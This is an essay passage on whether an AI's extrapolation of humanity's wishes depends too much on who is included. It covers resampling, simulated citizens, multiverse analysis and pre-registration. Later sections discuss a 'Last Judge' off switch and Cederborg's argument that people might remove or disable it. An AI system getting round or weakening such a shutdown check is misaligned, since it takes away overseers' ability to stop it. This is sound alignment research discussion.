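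In a trial of this method, a representative sample of 500 Americans considered three deliberately divisive questions. About 89% felt well represented, and about as many thought the final graph was fair even if other participants hadn't judged their own value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled these people as experts.

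That last result is a good reason to test the method by resampling. Women who have sought such advice are a small part of the sample, so removing their votes would barely change any count, but removing the values they contributed could change what everyone else judged wisest. Rerunning the votes on the existing set of values would miss this effect, so a proper test would repeat the interviews with different participants. The trial used a single sample, so we can't tell from it whether 500 other Americans, or 500 Indonesians, would put the same values at the top.

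### Simulated citizens

Language models make it easy to repeat a discussion with different starting groups. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models play invented Korean citizens, each with a detailed personal profile. These agents discussed a policy question in groups of six for three rounds, and each privately chose between two positions before the discussion and after every round. Some groups began with all six agents on one side, some with all six on the other, and some evenly split.

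With GPT-6-sol, their main model, the discussions ended close together on six of seven questions, whichever side the agents had started on. Results for two other models allow a rough calculation of the ratio. The starting difference is always six agents:

| Model | Question | Agents on side A at the end, if all began there | Agents on side A at the end, if none began there | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
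| GPT-4.1-mini | Climate technology | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Education and childcare | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Housing | 3.8 | 4.3 | 0.08 (order reversed) |
| GPT-6-luna | Climate technology | 6.0 | 2.3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6-luna | Education and childcare | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

These results aren't strong evidence for convergence. The design couldn't have found magnification, because the discussions started as far apart as possible. Each average also comes from at most four discussions. The agents also seem to have converged on the model's own leanings. With GPT-6-sol, the endpoints were on the side that most of the simulated citizens had chosen when surveyed, and on five of the seven questions the real Korean public's view was outside the range of endpoints.

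Whether the agents could hear one another hardly mattered either. In a control condition, each agent saw only its own earlier statements. For five of the six models, the average discussion ended within half an agent of where it had ended when the agents could hear one another. A simulation like this would make people's effects on one another look negligible even if they were large in real life.

The results also depended heavily on the instructions. Adding one line to an agent's first speaking prompt to remind it which side it was on sharply reduced changes of mind in every model, and almost eliminated them in GPT-6-sol. If no agent changes sides, the final difference equals the starting difference, so that one line could move the ratio from near zero to near one.

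Jang and colleagues then compared the models with real people. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers built 498 agents from the records of survey respondents, chosen to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. They gave the agents summaries of both sides' arguments before a discussion.

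Depending on the model, between 29% and 89% of these agents initially favoured resuming construction. After the discussion, the range narrowed to between 31% and 49%, so every model had a majority for halting, the opposite of what the panel decided. All six models could state the panel's decision when asked directly, so missing information doesn't explain the error. The comparison is slightly unfair because the real session included expert presentations and moderators, but it shows that agreement between simulations can increase while all of them are wrong about people.

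As in the PRISM follow-up, the simulated people also differed too little from one another. On three environmental questions, two real Koreans of the same sex, age band, education and region gave the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, compared with about 46% for two of GPT-6-sol's simulated citizens. Replacing one simulated citizen with another therefore changes less than replacing a real person would, and even a perfect simulation of the discussion would understate how much depends on who takes part.

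*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) suggests that fixing the study's poor match at the start would not be enough. It tested language models in a public-goods game, in which players repeatedly decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot. Eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none did by the last. A simple rule, under which players contribute more when others do, reproduced the human pattern, with contributions falling from 48% of each player's money to 7%. Ten of the eleven language models did not reproduce that decline.

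## How should the dependence be reported and acted on?

Together, these tests would give results that suggest different conclusions. For groups A to D, the bootstrap makes X's lead look secure, but leaving out group D reverses it. Two researchers could each accurately report only one of these results and leave their readers with opposite impressions. A fixed one-page summary with a line for every test makes such selective reporting harder.

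### One page for groups A to D

| | Under the mean | Under a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| People and weights | 1,000 people, equal weights | The same |
| Outcome and margin | X, by +0.10 | X, by 55% to 45% |
| Redraws that agree | 98.4% | Over 99.9% |
| Groups whose removal reverses the outcome | A and D | A |
| Smallest flipping set | 26 people | 101 people |
| Tipping weights | A 44.4%, B 36.4%, C 19.0%, D 2.6% | A 44.4%, B 36.4%, C 22.7%, D none |
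| Not rerun | The extrapolation itself | The same |

If the 1,000 people are the whole population rather than a sample, the entry for redraws should be "not applicable".

The last line is the easiest to leave out, but it affects how to read the others, which treat everyone's extrapolated preferences as fixed. If 60 people support X because of an argument from Ben and Carla, the smallest flipping set is really two people. The line should also list variations in method that nobody tried, such as a longer period of reflection, and groups the recruiters could not reach.

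### Why not a single score?

Combining these lines into one stability score is a problem because they can rank two populations in opposite orders. Take the earlier population in which five people favour X at +21 and the other 995 lean very slightly towards Y. It has the same mean and standard error as groups A to D. X wins the 99.3% of redraws that include at least one of the five, so by this measure X is slightly safer than it is with groups A to D. But removing five people is enough to reverse the outcome, compared with 26 for groups A to D.

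A score would have to give each of these two facts a weight. If it averaged the share of redraws that X wins and the size of the smallest flipping set as a share of the population, groups A to D would score higher, 50.5% to 49.9%. If it gave the redraws nine times as much weight, groups A to D would score lower. The data don't determine the right weights, so whoever designs the score decides which population looks more stable.

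The same conflict occurs in the chatbot rankings, where removing a small fraction of the votes could undo a lead that bootstrap intervals supported. Huang and colleagues encourage people who use such leaderboards to run the removal test before publishing results. For about 50,000 votes, the test took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

### When the outcome is a list

CEV is supposed to return a set of shared wishes, which has no single margin. A summary can instead show which wishes survive under each population. Suppose the people in groups A to D also consider three other proposals, and a wish counts as shared if at least two-thirds support it:

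| Proposed wish | Everyone | Without A | Without B | Without C | Without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent human extinction | 98% | 97% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Stop people ageing | 76% | 62% | 83% | 79% | 76% |
| Let chimpanzees take part later | 67% | 64% | 61% | 75% | 65% |

The wish to prevent extinction holds in every population tested, and the wish to stop ageing holds in most of them. The wish about chimpanzees holds only when everyone is included or when C is left out.

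"Holds under most" can be misleading because the populations overlap. The wish to stop ageing passes only in the four populations that include group A, which makes up at least half of each, so the four results are closer to one repeated result than to four independent confirmations. Writing "fails without A" is more informative.

The same applies to rankings. On Chatbot Arena, removing three votes changed the top five only by swapping the fifth- and sixth-ranked models. Calling the whole top five unstable would exaggerate the problem.

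### Running every reasonable version

Researchers in other fields also face many defensible ways to prepare the same data. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed running the analysis on every reasonable version of the data and reporting all the results. They tested this on a published finding that fertility affects how religious women are, with an effect that depends on whether they are single. The original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile and whether a woman dating one partner counted as single. Combining the reasonable options gave 120 versions of the first study's data. Only seven, including the published one, produced a statistically significant effect.

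The same can be done for groups A to D. Five populations (everyone, and everyone without each group in turn), three weighting rules (by person, by group, and by the square root of group size) and two aggregation rules make 30 runs. X wins 18 of them, Y wins 11, and one is a tie:

| Who is included | Runs that X wins, out of six |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4 |
| Everyone except A | 1 |
| Everyone except B | 6 |
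| Everyone except C | 6 |
| Everyone except D | 1 |

X's share of wins depends on which runs are included, so winning 60% of them doesn't mean X has a 60% chance of being the right choice. Twelve of its 18 wins come from runs that leave out B or C, the groups that oppose it. Without those runs, X wins only six of the remaining 18. There is no natural way to decide how many runs of each kind to include. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to this kind of analysis, makes the general point that a result isn't more likely to be correct because it appears in more runs.

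They also distinguish choices that are defensible from choices that are interchangeable. Two census dates are roughly interchangeable because both are attempts to count the same population. The mean and the majority vote are both defensible, but they measure different things, since only the mean reflects how strongly people feel. "Everyone alive" and "everyone who has ever lived" aren't interchangeable either. Results from choices that aren't interchangeable belong in separate tables, so that nobody averages them.

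The exercise is mainly useful for finding which choices matter. Steegen and colleagues suggest working on those choices until fewer versions remain reasonable, for example by measuring something better or developing a more precise theory. For groups A to D, this would mean finding out whether the recruiters reached enough people in D, and debating whether the strength of preferences should count.

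### Acting on an unstable result

The most cautious rule is to act only on wishes that hold under every tested population. In the example, the AI would prevent extinction and do nothing about ageing or chimpanzees. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want something close to this from CEV, namely "emergency first aid" for civilisation rather than decisions about its whole future.

But the rule is too strict if taken literally. Almost any policy will fail if the half of the population that supports it is left out, and anyone who wants to block an action can keep adding populations to the list until one rejects it. A project could test removing only groups below a certain size, such as 10% of people. Of groups A to D, only D is that small, so X would fail under the mean and pass under a majority vote.

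Doing nothing also has drawbacks. Arbital gives the example of two people who want juice when you can bring only one kind. If there is no kind they both like, you can look for one that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind. Similarly, disagreement about pizza toppings would be a poor reason to refuse to feed starving people.

Keeping options open is less drastic than doing nothing. Yudkowsky's response to spread also seems reasonable when starting populations disagree, since in both cases the AI doesn't know which answer to act on. If the choice is between building a dam and leaving the river alone, waiting keeps both options possible. But if one option is a cure for a fatal disease, waiting removes that option for everyone who dies in the meantime.

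Another approach is to require more agreement for positive steps than for vetoes. Yudkowsky gave the example of an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He didn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but he thought it probably would justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. A project could similarly take a positive step only if the case for it holds under every tested population, but block an action if an objection to it holds under just one or two.

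Applying this rule requires a way to tell a positive step from a veto, and the wording of a proposal isn't enough. "Stop people ageing" sounds like a veto, but it would change nearly everyone's life. Yudkowsky's criterion was how much of the future is at stake, so ruling out a narrow range of possible futures should require little agreement, while steering into a narrow range should require a lot. By that standard, ending ageing needs broad agreement because it rules out a very wide range of futures. However, nobody has shown how to measure how wide a range is, so difficult cases would still depend on judgement.

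Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules later in the same document. He worried that if changing the procedure also required broad agreement, the programmers' first version would be almost impossible to replace. He therefore wanted a side that won strongly enough to be able to rewrite the procedure without compromising. That avoids locking in the programmers' mistakes, but it relaxes the requirement where the starting population may matter most. A rewritten procedure could exclude someone from every later decision, whereas exclusion from a single decision can be corrected in the next.

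### Is sensitivity a fault?

A procedure that always chose Y would pass every test in this family, because no change in the starting population could alter its answer. But it would also make including any group pointless, since its members' wishes could never affect the result. Counting people's wishes therefore requires some sensitivity to who is included.

Keeping a group's members and changing their preferences is a better test of whether the group has any influence than leaving it out. Under a majority vote, removing D doesn't change the outcome, but if all 50 members of D switched to Y, the vote would be tied at 500 each. Changing preferences also distinguishes a group that was ignored from one that agreed with everyone else. If everyone wants to prevent extinction, removing a group won't change the outcome, even if the procedure took its preferences into account.

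Some systems limit sensitivity deliberately. Differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without exposing anyone's data, limits how much one person's presence can change the probability of any result. Suppose a procedure allows each person to change the probability of X by a factor of at most 1.01. The 50 members of D could then change it by a factor of at most 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. If X had a 30% chance without them, they could raise it to no more than 49%, however strongly they felt. The limit for the 500 members of A is a factor of about 145, which is effectively no limit. The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* lists this as a fairness problem because the method hides the contribution of small groups by design, and avoiding their exclusion is very hard.

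The case against sensitivity is that if removing 5% of people reverses the outcome, it depends on the decision to include them. Someone who thought those people should not count would have an equally good argument for Y. Sensitivity also gives people a motive to fight over how the AI starts, and avoiding that was one of Yudkowsky's aims. He joked that the outcome might depend on the program's random seeds, and that he would choose them by rolling dice. Few people would fight over a seed, because nobody knows which one favours them, but anyone who has read the one-page summary knows that X's opponents would benefit from excluding D.

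Whether this dependence is a fault depends on why someone might leave the group out. If the only reason is that recruiters failed to reach its members, the outcome should change when they are included, and the recruitment is at fault. If the members are living people with the same claim to take part as anyone else, leaving them out is a useful test but not a serious alternative. The dependence is more troubling when reasonable people disagree about who should be included, as they do about future generations. In that case the procedure has not resolved the disagreement, and calling its outcome "what humanity wants" would hide this.

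### Choosing the people after seeing the outcome

All these tests produce alternative outcomes, and someone may like one of them better than the original. They could easily find a respectable reason for using the population that produced it, such as that D's members hold extreme views or that B's recruits were unrepresentative. Yudkowsky used "gerrymandering", the term for drawing electoral districts to favour one party, to describe searching through acceptable solutions for one that suits you especially well.

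His limit of about three tries, or 1.6 bits of influence, is best applied to the number of different outcomes, not the number of runs. If X and Y are the only outcomes, choosing among the 30 runs gives at most one bit of influence, which is still enough to decide between them.

The limit also reduces the chance of accepting a flawed version. According to Arbital, if a project needed a dozen tries, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. Suppose every attempt is flawed and each has an independent 10% chance of passing the checks. The chance that at least one passes is 27% with three tries, 72% with twelve and 81% with sixteen.

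If people's extrapolated wishes didn't agree, Yudkowsky thought it would be acceptable to try other plausible definitions of what people want, provided that the search looked only for agreement, covered few options and stopped at the first adequate one. Meeting these conditions wouldn't make a search through populations acceptable, because the easiest way to find agreement is to exclude people who disagree. If group A unanimously supports X and group B unanimously supports Y, a search that looked only for agreement could return either X or Y, depending on which group it tried first.

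### A judge who can only say yes or no

Checking the outcome before acting on it carries risks, as does acting without checking. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build an AI to carry out their CEV, look at the result and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they override it, they lose the benefit of asking what they would want on reflection. But if they don't look and have made a technical mistake, the AI could destroy them.

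Yudkowsky's compromise was the Last Judge, who can stop the AI but not redirect it: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Yudkowsky wanted the judge to be tolerant and broad-minded. Arbital adds that if the judge says no, the programmers should learn nothing else, and suggests putting the volunteer judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no.

The limit on tries also matters, because a judge who can reject outcomes indefinitely, with the programmers trying a new population each time, can steer the result by waiting for one they prefer.

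Thomas Cederborg, who found the problem with the random dictator, argues against relying on this safeguard in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*. The switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it. Sensible people might disable it after it had stopped the AI several times, if they thought it was faulty and feared that a rival was about to launch something worse. He is mainly concerned with versions in which the judge is also extrapolated, because such a judge may share the flaw he or she is supposed to detect, particularly if the designers accept only judges who approve of the method that produced them. Resampling wouldn't reveal such a flaw, since it changes the people but keeps the method. Cederborg doesn't object to having a judge, but compares it to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver believes it makes crashes harmless.

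### Deciding before looking

Researchers usually guard against choosing a convenient analysis by committing to one in advance. With groups A to D, X passes under the mean if the requirement is that it win 95% of redraws, but fails because of D if the requirement is that no group smaller than 10% of people be able to reverse the outcome. Both requirements sound reasonable, so anyone who already knew the results could justify either verdict.

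A project should therefore fix its starting population, list of groups, weighting rules and thresholds before it runs anything. Committing to a single analysis would hide how much the result depends on other reasonable choices. Short and colleagues recommend registering the whole set of runs and the reasons for including each one. Otherwise researchers can drop unfavourable runs afterwards, or leave out the ones they expect to be unfavourable from the start. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016), a reply to work on multiverse analysis, warns that stating a hypothesis in advance can even encourage researchers to construct data that support it. A project that announces that it expects humanity to want X should therefore also say which results would make it give up X.

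Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky would delete the adviser's own name from any advice about what an AI should do, which leaves only general principles. This suggests a test for choosing the starting population. "Include everyone alive" passes, but "include everyone except my opponents" doesn't.

It also helps if the people who run the tests are not the ones who choose what to do. The testers could replace the policies' names with codes, so that nobody setting a threshold knows which policy it favours. This would work for X and Y, but not for a list of wishes, because the wishes can be recognised from their content.

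Publishing every run makes it much harder to hide an inconvenient one. But if a project published its smallest flipping set while people could still change their minds or drop out, manipulators would know exactly whom to approach. It would be safer to publish after recording everyone's starting preferences.

Publication is harder to reconcile with the Last Judge. If the programmers read the outcome of every run, they would face the temptation that the judge is meant to spare them. A computer could compare the outcomes and reveal only how many agreed, and the full outcomes could be published after the AI had started. But if the judge stopped the AI, publishing the rejected outcomes would give the programmers the information that Arbital's proposal withholds from them before their next attempt.
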